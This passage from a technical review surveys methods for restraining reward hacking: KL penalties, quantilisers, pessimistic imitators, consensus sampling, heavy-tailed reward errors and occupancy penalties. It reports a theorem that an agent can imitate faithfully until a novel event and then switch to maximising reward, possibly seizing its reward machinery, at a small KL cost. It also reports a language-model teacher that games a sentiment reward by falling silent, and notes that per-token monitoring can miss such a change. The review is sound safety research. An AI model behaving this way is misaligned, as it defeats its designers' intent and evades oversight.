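Two standard forms of regularisation did not stop the collapse, and deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, did not fully prevent it. Setting a minimum variance keeps the divergence finite but does not stop it from pulling the agent towards poor guesses. The neural-network clones in the experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01.

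The remedy that worked was to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a non-parametric model that compares each new state with all the recorded ones. A function k measures the similarity of two states. In the simplest case, with one recorded state s₁, no noise and k(s, s) = 1, the predicted variance in state s is

1 − k(s, s₁)².

The variance is 0 at the recorded state, 0.75 where the similarity is 0.5, and 1 in a state unlike any in the record. The penalty is therefore strict near the demonstrations and loose elsewhere, where the agent can learn from the reward.

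On three simulated locomotion tasks, each with 15 demonstrations, this method beat every earlier method that Rudner and colleagues tried. On the door task, with 25 demonstrations, its success rate reached a stable 90% within 100,000 steps of interaction, a quarter of what the previous leading method needed. To isolate the effect of the variance, they also ran the door task with reference policies that all shared the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time on its own. Agents succeeded at most 20% of the time when the variance came from neural networks, including ensembles, and nearly 100% of the time when it came from the Gaussian process.

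The method also worked with very little data. In one locomotion task, a single demonstration was as effective as 15. The extra computation was modest for small datasets but grew with their size. The time per training round rose from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 data points and to 47 with 15,000.

These experiments used demonstrations to speed up learning from a reward that the researchers trusted. When the reward is flawed, a weak penalty in unfamiliar states is a problem. In the numerical example, raising σ₀ to 1 reduces the penalty for the same departure to 1.9 nats. Representing uncertainty accurately makes the agent easier to train, but it also reduces the penalty for any exploit outside the demonstrations.

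### What a careful imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction. Its candidate models of the demonstrator are all the programs that could compute a policy. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simple programs count for more. The imitator then reweights the programs by how well they predict the record and averages their predictions. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists use it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

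The theorem concerns an agent that meets an event E for the first time. E might be anything a short program can recognise. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every program p, there is another program p′ that behaves exactly like p until E happens and then chooses actions to earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The program p′ is longer than p by some number of bits Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward function and how near to the maximum the program should get, along with a fixed amount of code for the search.
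3. Until E happens, p and p′ make identical predictions. No record from before E can therefore favour one over the other, and p′ keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of p.
4. When E happens, all the modified programs begin to maximise reward. Together they hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximiser gives it.
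5. The log-ratio between the maximiser and the imitator is therefore never more than Δ ln 2, and neither is its average, KL(maximiser‖imitator).

Each bit of description uses at most 0.69 nats of the agent's allowance. If Δ were 100 bits, the agent could switch to near-maximal reward using at most 69 nats in total, whether it then took a hundred actions or a million. The bound doesn't include the demonstrator's own habits. Even if people would never seize control of the machinery that issues their rewards, an imitator that has only watched them before E can't rule out that they would do so afterwards. The agent can also keep its whole allowance for the switch by imitating faithfully until E happens.

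More data helps only by including simple events that had not happened before, and there are very many of these. After a million steps, for example, "step ten million" has not yet happened, and it takes only a few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. A safe KL budget grows just as slowly.

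The theorem proves that a policy close to the reference policy can earn near-maximal reward, but not that training will find it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined this limit in 400 training runs on short text puzzles. Whether a model learned a new action depended largely on how often, before training, it would already have taken that action and won. An action with a probability of 2^−100 would in practice never come up in such attempts. The danger is greater when an agent can find a strategy by planning, without first trying it by chance, or when the reference policy already makes the strategy fairly likely.

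Replacing KL with total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into another, could make matters worse. In the four-action example, an agent allowed to move 0.1 of probability will move all 0.1 from A to D, which lowers its average true reward from 1.477 to −0.62. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the proxy ever gain probability, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Any finite limit on KL at least forbids actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

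### A teacher that falls silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, to write a student's side of a conversation. The agent wrote the teacher's side. For each student reply, it earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. Conversations ended after 256 tokens. The reference policy was the same Mixtral model, continuing the teacher's lines.

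The researchers first tried the standard method, which penalizes divergence at every token with a fixed coefficient. They couldn't find a coefficient that worked. When it was low, agents ignored the penalty once they found a high-reward strategy, and when it was high, they didn't learn at all. The researchers therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, 10 nats for some agents and 20 for others.

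When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. When allowed only 10 nats, the teacher could not guarantee silence, but it used nearly the whole allowance to make silence more likely.

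OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Pair of teachers | Less optimised teacher was better | Less optimised teacher was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised Mixtral and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Unoptimised Mixtral and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The agents may have moved further from real people than from Mixtral. If an agent reproduced only those human conversations that show some rare pattern, its divergence from the humans would be ln(1/p), where p is the frequency of the pattern, so 10 nats corresponds to one conversation in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agents were probably more than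 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. This inference is reasonable, but it is a guess about the training data rather than a measurement, and web text contains many odd and repetitive documents.

The evidence comes from one language model, Mixtral, with one reward and seven training runs. Three runs had a KL budget of 20 nats and four had 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The experiment shows that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that earns reward while staying within a small KL budget. The theorem also requires near-maximal policies to be simple in general, which the experiment did not test, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal. The experiment also did not test the theorem's trigger, an unprecedented event. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian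 imitator, though its training minimises the same kind of divergence.

### Total and per-token divergence

The KL divergence over a whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens allows an average of 0.08 nats per token. Doubling the conversation's length under the same budget halves the average to 0.04 nats, which might seem to keep the agent closer to the reference policy.

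Cohen and colleagues tested this by training the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. Teachers with a 10-nat budget were silent in about the same share of their turns as before, and those with a 20-nat budget were silent in a larger share. Most of the divergence came from the switch to silence, so a longer conversation spread it over more tokens but did not reverse the change. Similarly, a 69-nat switch followed by a million actions would average only 0.00007 nats per action. A developer who monitors only the per-token figure could miss a complete change of behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues advise tracking the total.

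### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It also keeps several models of the demonstrator, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

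Suppose two equally plausible models remain in the four-action example:

| Choice | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.10 |

An agent that always picks D is only ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats from the average, which a Bayesian imitator would use, but it is infinitely far from the minimum.

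The guarantee has a one-line proof. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the plausible models, the minimum can't exceed the true probability of any action. Replacing the true probability with the minimum therefore makes every log-ratio at least as large, so

KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator).

An agent that stays within 10 nats of this imitator is thus within 10 nats of the demonstrator, which ordinary imitation does not ensure.

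The proof depends on keeping the true policy in the plausible set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rank the models by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it. A model whose weight is at least α is always kept, because the combined weight is never more than 1. The true policy's weight can fall through bad luck, but a standard result on fair bets shows that it has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value. If the true policy starts with weight w, the chance that it ever leaves the set is therefore at most α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, that chance is at most 1%.

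This protection means the agent sometimes can't act alone. If the models disagree enough that 10% of the probability is left over at every step, each unaided action uses at least ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, so a limit of 20 nats is reached within about 190 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and, ideally, hand the decision to a person.

Requests for help become rarer with experience. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

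expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, θₜ can't stay above any fixed level forever. The total number of requests can still be infinite, as it would be if θₜ fell as 1/√t. The bound is also very large, about 10²⁰ with four actions and the values of w and α above, so it would allow an agent to ask at every step of any practical run.

A toy example suggests that an imitator can need far less help in practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and an imitator with about half a million models of how the agent chooses. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. About 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of them. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, the imitator's models included the agent's true policy,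 which is hard to arrange when the demonstrator is a real person.

### Deferring to a mentor

The idea of acting on the worst plausible case came from an earlier reinforcement learning agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). That agent has many models of the world rather than of the demonstrator. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%, and picks the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. It can also defer to a mentor, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might get much more reward than the chosen policy would in its worst case. It always defers if the worst case for every policy is zero.

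Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event, even if the designers never thought to describe that event.

The proof of this second result uses almost the same argument as the one against the Bayesian imitator. For any event E that has not yet happened, the agent has a model in which the world behaves normally until E, after which the reward is zero forever. Past data can't rule this model out. If it is among the models the agent consults, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so the agent prefers some other action or defers to the mentor. These untestable possibilities give a maximiser some probability to exploit when a system averages over its models, but they keep a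 system that plans for the worst case away from anything new.

The guarantee covers only events that have never happened before. If the mentor has picked D even once, the guarantee no longer covers picking D. The agent also doesn't become a copy of its mentor. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails with a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

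Later work shows when asking for help can succeed. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the rate of asking can fall to zero while the agent's performance approaches the mentor's. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives an algorithm for when no mentor is available, which abstains on inputs too different from those it has seen. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) defers to one of several mentors when the value it expects falls too low, and eventually performs at least as well as each of them almost all of the time.

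### Towards a practical version

Cohen and colleagues could not test a pessimistic reference policy because nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of one. Computing one exactly requires weighing an enormous number of possible demonstrators and finding the lowest probability that any plausible one assigns to an action. Ordinary training produces a single network and does not identify the alternatives that fit the data about as well.

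Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of networks as a substitute where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Rudner and colleagues found that ensembles remained overconfident away from the demonstrations, which supports this caution. Taking the minimum across the networks does not remove a mistake they all share.

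Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a tractable relative of the pessimistic imitator, though they designed it for a different problem. Their method combines k models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

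If the method accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. When s = 1 and R = 1, the method returns each output with a probability equal to the lowest of that output's probabilities under the models, and otherwise abstains. This is the pessimistic rule for a fixed set of models.

The models may agree too rarely to produce an answer. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe pair's probabilities, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which also raises the bound on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues warn that for language models the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. A pessimistic imitator that works token by token faces a similar problem.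 If its models left 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, it would finish a 256-token answer without asking for help only 8% of the time. Both methods look more promising for short or tightly constrained answers.

Even a tractable version would share quantilisation's weakness on tasks beyond the demonstrator's ability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum discussion of the proposal, one participant answers this objection by arguing that if designers can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another thinks rewards extend further, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without understanding every step that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly accept the objection, and expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best a machine could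 achieve.

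## Penalising departures from the demonstrator's action choices

Developers of language models usually run reinforcement learning with a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from an ordinary imitator. They rarely use exact quantilisers or pessimistic imitators. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the KL penalty the most popular way to restrain over-optimisation, and reports that most systems trained on human feedback used it as of 2026.

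### The objective and its optimum

For a single decision, the agent maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward and β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of proxy reward. For a language model, the "action" a is a whole response. The training algorithm can't sum over every possible response, so it samples some and gives each the penalised reward

R(a) = r(a) − β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)],

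whose average under π is J. The log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so developers can charge the penalty token by token.

The best policy has a simple form:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(a) in the objective makes π_ref cancel, leaving

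J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Under π*, every action has the same penalised reward, β ln Z. If one action had a higher penalised reward, the agent could gain by choosing it more often, until the growing log-ratio cancelled the advantage.

The penalty rewards the agent for choosing actions that are likely under the reference policy, through the term β Σ π(a) ln π_ref(a). It also rewards entropy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which measures how widely the agent spreads its choices. Without the entropy term, the agent would always pick a single action. In the four-action example with β = 9, this action would be A, which scores 1 + 9 ln 0.60 = −3.6, compared with −8.8 for the runner-up, B.

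### The penalty in the four-action example

With both terms in place, the optimal policies are as follows:

| β | Chance of D | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation) | 0.1% | 1.507 | 1.477 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.26% | 1.572 | 1.495 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.54% | 1.639 | 1.477 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 1.800 | 1.311 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.268 | 0.410 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 79% | 8.337 | −15.4 | 5.0 |

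The true reward peaks at about 1.495, near β = 9. This improves on the demonstrator by 0.018, just over 1% of what the agent would gain by always picking C. Below about β = 5, the agent does worse than the demonstrator. At β = 2, its true reward is only 0.41, even though it is still within 0.26 nats of the reference policy.

The gain is so small because the optimum depends exponentially on the proxy reward. C's proxy reward is 2 higher than A's and D's is 9 higher, so any β that doubles the probability of C relative to A multiplies the probability of D relative to A by 2^4.5, or about 23. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 did much better on this problem because it raised C and D by the same factor of ten.

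The penalty also sets no cap on how much the agent can raise the probability of one high-scoring action. Suppose D's proxy reward were 100 instead of 10. At β = 9, the best setting in the table, the agent would then pick D 98% of the time. Always picking D would incur a penalty of 9 × 6.91 = 62 points, well below the proxy reward of 100. The quantiliser would still pick D 1% of the time, because it uses only the ranking of the actions.

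The penalty works better when the exploit is milder. If D's proxy reward were 4, with everything else unchanged, a β of about 0.8 would raise the true reward to 1.89. So how well the penalty works depends heavily on how far the proxy overstates the worst actions, which designers usually don't know.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r(a)/β) as the likelihood, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

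In their derivation the reward is never positive, so its exponential can be interpreted as a probability. For instance, if r(a) is the log-probability that response a is inoffensive, then with β = 1 the optimum is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the response being inoffensive. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not π*, so this interpretation applies to any reward with a maximum.

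In the four-action example, we can subtract 10 from each proxy reward. With β = 9, the likelihoods are then 0.37 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.46 for C and 1 for D. An agent could draw an action from the demonstrator's distribution, keep it with probability equal to its likelihood, and draw again if it is rejected. The kept actions would follow π* exactly, with no reinforcement learning. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence for whole sequences of states, with the aim of simulating reinforcement learning for "black-box" agents.

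On this reading, β sets how much weight the agent gives the reward as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the update is modest when the penalty is strong, and that using a weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as close to absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to explain why language models need the penalty. An agent that only maximises reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or share it among several that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments in translation, dialogue and code generation where reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. Avoiding collapse is therefore a reason to stay near existing data, in addition to wrong rewards, sparse data and unstable learning. This reason is weaker where one good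 answer is enough, and Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the best translation or summary.

They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Reinforcement learning without a KL term degrades the model, while some methods that minimise a different KL divergence, and so aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning, do about as well as reinforcement learning with the term. They therefore credit the success of both approaches to staying close to a target distribution.

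That may be right about fluency, but it doesn't help with a wrong reward. The Bayesian view separates choosing the wrong target from approximating the target badly, and using a flawed proxy means choosing the wrong target. In the four-action example with β = 2, the inference is exact and the true reward is still 0.41, because the evidence in favour of D is false. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards can be exploited and that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β.

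### From melodies to chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought the penalty into the training of sequence models to address a similar problem. In *Sequence Tutor*, they first trained a neural network to predict the next note in a collection of 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for composing melodies that followed rules such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They knew that the rules didn't fully describe good music, so they used a KL penalty to preserve what the network had learned from the songs.

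The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero. In a listening study with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies from all three versions of the method to those from the original network. For comparison, the researchers trained a network on the rules alone. The original network assigned this network's notes about the same probability as notes picked at random from the 38 options.

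A second experiment, on drug-like molecules, went less well. The researchers found that the network could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter formula "N" or by writing long chains of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both. The trained network then wrote valid formulas 35.8% of the time, up from 30.3%, and its molecules were easier to synthesise. But their average score for overall drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The network favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, which scored well on the other measures and were also likely under the reference policy, so the penalty for departing from that policy did little to discourage them.

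Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rules with a reward learned from people's choices of the best of four passages. This was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used the penalty to keep the model's output varied and to keep the model in the range where the learned reward was valid. In tasks that asked for a certain style, the penalty was also part of the task definition, since people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

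After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote cheerful passages that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. In summarisation, models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the source. People rated these summaries highly, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the penalty did not stop the models from exploiting the raters' shortcut.

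In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the reference policy was a model trained on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The penalty again served to keep the output varied and close to what the reward model was trained on. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this penalty to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times the size trained only by imitation. The summaries got worse, though, when the policy was optimised more heavily against the reward model.

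OpenAI then applied the method to many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes training a reference policy on demonstrations by hired labellers, then penalising divergence from it at each token to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. The trained models did worse on some public language benchmarks, so the researchers added a third term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text. A likely reason for the decline is that the penalty measures divergence only on the prompts used in training, so it preserves the model's other abilities only indirectly.

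More recent work on reasoning often uses the penalty mainly to keep the model exploring. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.0001 helped to stop the model's entropy from collapsing early in training. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, entropy collapsed within about 40 steps without the penalty, and accuracy then levelled off. Accuracy kept improving when the researchers started β at 0.005, cut it to 0.001 at step 40 and removed the penalty at step 80. *Magistral* (2025) describes trying to measure the divergence from a moving average of the model's own weights, but the developers dropped this because adjusting the limit on each update was simpler.

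*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps a fixed reference model but weights the penalty at each token by that model's certainty. This leaves the agent freer to depart from the reference model where that model is uncertain. The weighted penalty beat the standard one on addition problems, but it doesn't correct for a reference model that is confidently wrong.

Settings like these offer little protection against a flawed reward. If a response earns 1 for passing the check and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy at β = 0.005 multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, and it boosts incorrect responses that pass as much as correct ones. A penalty also doesn't tie the final policy to a demonstrator if it ends at zero or if its reference follows the model's own weights.

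### When the error has a heavy tail

In the four-action example, action D did more damage the more the proxy overstated its reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this effect in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and look at how often the reference policy produces extreme values of each.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(tx) P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Financial returns are a common example. All other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

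When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 2. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(U/β) moves the average of V to 1/β and the average of X to 4/β. At β = 0.5, the true reward has risen by 2 and the error by 8, at a divergence of 10 nats. The proxy overstates the improvement fivefold, but the true reward keeps rising as β falls. Kwa and colleagues state a theorem that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the expected true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

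The theorem needs lighter tails than its wording suggests. Suppose X and V are exponentially distributed with means 1 and 0.5, so both are light-tailed by the definition above. As β falls towards 1, the average of V rises only from 0.5 to 1, while the average of X goes to infinity. Below β = 1, the objective has no maximum. The result holds when the tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

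With a heavy-tailed error, an agent can gain as much proxy reward as it likes at almost no divergence. The construction is short:

1. Choose a large threshold t and a target c.
2. Raise the probability of errors above t to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room.
3. The average error is now at least about c, since errors above t average more than t.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t) ln[1/P(X > t)]. A heavy tail means that the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

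Suppose, for example, that P(X > x) = x⁻² for every x above 1. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million under the reference policy, and they average 20,000.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 0.00024 |

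In the first row, the agent behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time. If the error is independent of the true reward, the true reward doesn't change. No choice of β prevents this when the proxy is heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite for every β and so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Another theorem extends the result to models that generate text one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. Any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some choice of token probabilities, and the total divergence is the same.

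Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their result the true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's, which is milder than reward hacking as defined earlier. But this result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the responses with extreme errors are also harmful, the agent in the first row gives a harmful response one time in a thousand, and the divergence of 0.01 nats gives almost no warning of it.

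The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among the reference policy's actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilisation. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward. As the threshold rises, the expected true reward then falls back to the reference policy's average, because a very high proxy reward almost always comes from a very large error. The quantiliser's bound on hidden cost still applies, but a small q brings no gain in true reward over the reference policy.

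### Tests on two reward models

Whether this matters for language models depends on the tails of the score distributions that real reward models produce. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, a far more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

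Rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's rewards on random text were ambiguous. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can be heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many inputs and so a highest reward. The relevant test is whether the distribution looks heavy-tailed over the range an agent can reach.

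Random sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran a search algorithm to find sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. An agent that used this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 in reward, which is too little to justify the penalty. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and a stronger search might find a better exploit.

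These findings are reassuring about the most extreme failure, but other researchers had found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Light tails and independence should together prevent this, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. Responses that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike, so selecting for error would also select for low quality.

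Weaker assumptions, such as the error averaging zero at every value of V, are not enough. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples that meets this condition, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. An agent that selects for very high proxy rewards then gets almost all of them from this middle range. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of V as 0. The correct value is 1, because the selection favours the top of the range, but their conclusion still holds because the true reward stops rising.

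They are also unsure which policy training would reach. The theorem on heavy tails shows that policies with high proxy reward and tiny divergence exist, but not whether an algorithm would find one. They think it more likely that both the proxy reward and the divergence would grow, in which case the true reward might grow too.

They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Suppose an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. It can then make the exploits more extreme while keeping the divergence the same, either by making them rarer or by letting quality slip back towards the reference policy's level. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, it loses less by giving up quality. They argue this informally and have not tested it.

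### Limiting the tail

One remedy is to make the proxy reward bounded or light-tailed. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

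*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead changes the penalty, replacing KL with a stricter Rényi divergence of order above 1. The optimal policy then reweights the reference probabilities by a truncated power of the reward rather than an exponential. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the agent can inflate the proxy if the reward has "sub-Weibull" tails. These fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ, which allows some heavy tails but not power laws such as x⁻².

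For that power law, Hölder's inequality gives a similar limit at any order above 2. At order 3, the three policies in the table above are 8.1, 10.4 and 19.6 nats from the reference policy, but their KL divergences from it are all at most 0.0105 nats.

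## Penalising departures from the situations the demonstrator reaches

The penalties in the previous section compare the agent with the reference policy one choice at a time, but small differences can add up over a long task. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The agent doses insulin, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy emphasises the cost of the insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its doses stay close to the reference policy's, but the shortfall accumulates and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

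Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state. An agent that keeps the patient's glucose at levels rarely reached under the reference policy then receives a large penalty, even if each dose looks ordinary.

### Correlated proxies

Designers usually have some typical behaviour in mind when they choose a reward, and under that behaviour the reward tracks what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

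r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true)/σ_true].

The means, the standard deviations σ and the outer average all use the reference policy's occupancy measure. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Their traffic task fits both definitions. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. Under this policy, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. An agent that maximises average speed stops its car on the on-ramp, as Pan and colleagues' larger agents did, and commute times on the ramp grow without limit. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a correlation measured on their driving does not reveal this failure.

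The definition is deliberately loose, so a correlated proxy can be wrong by any amount in places the reference policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues note that only the true reward, up to scaling, satisfied an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy. A learned reward can also qualify as a correlated proxy. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

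### A lower bound on the true reward

For any agent that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Each gain is the agent's average discounted reward per step minus the reference policy's. Dividing by σ scales the gain by the ordinary variation in that reward. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. The square root is the largest part of the proxy gain that could be spurious. It grows with this divergence and is zero if the correlation is perfect.

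The proof is short:

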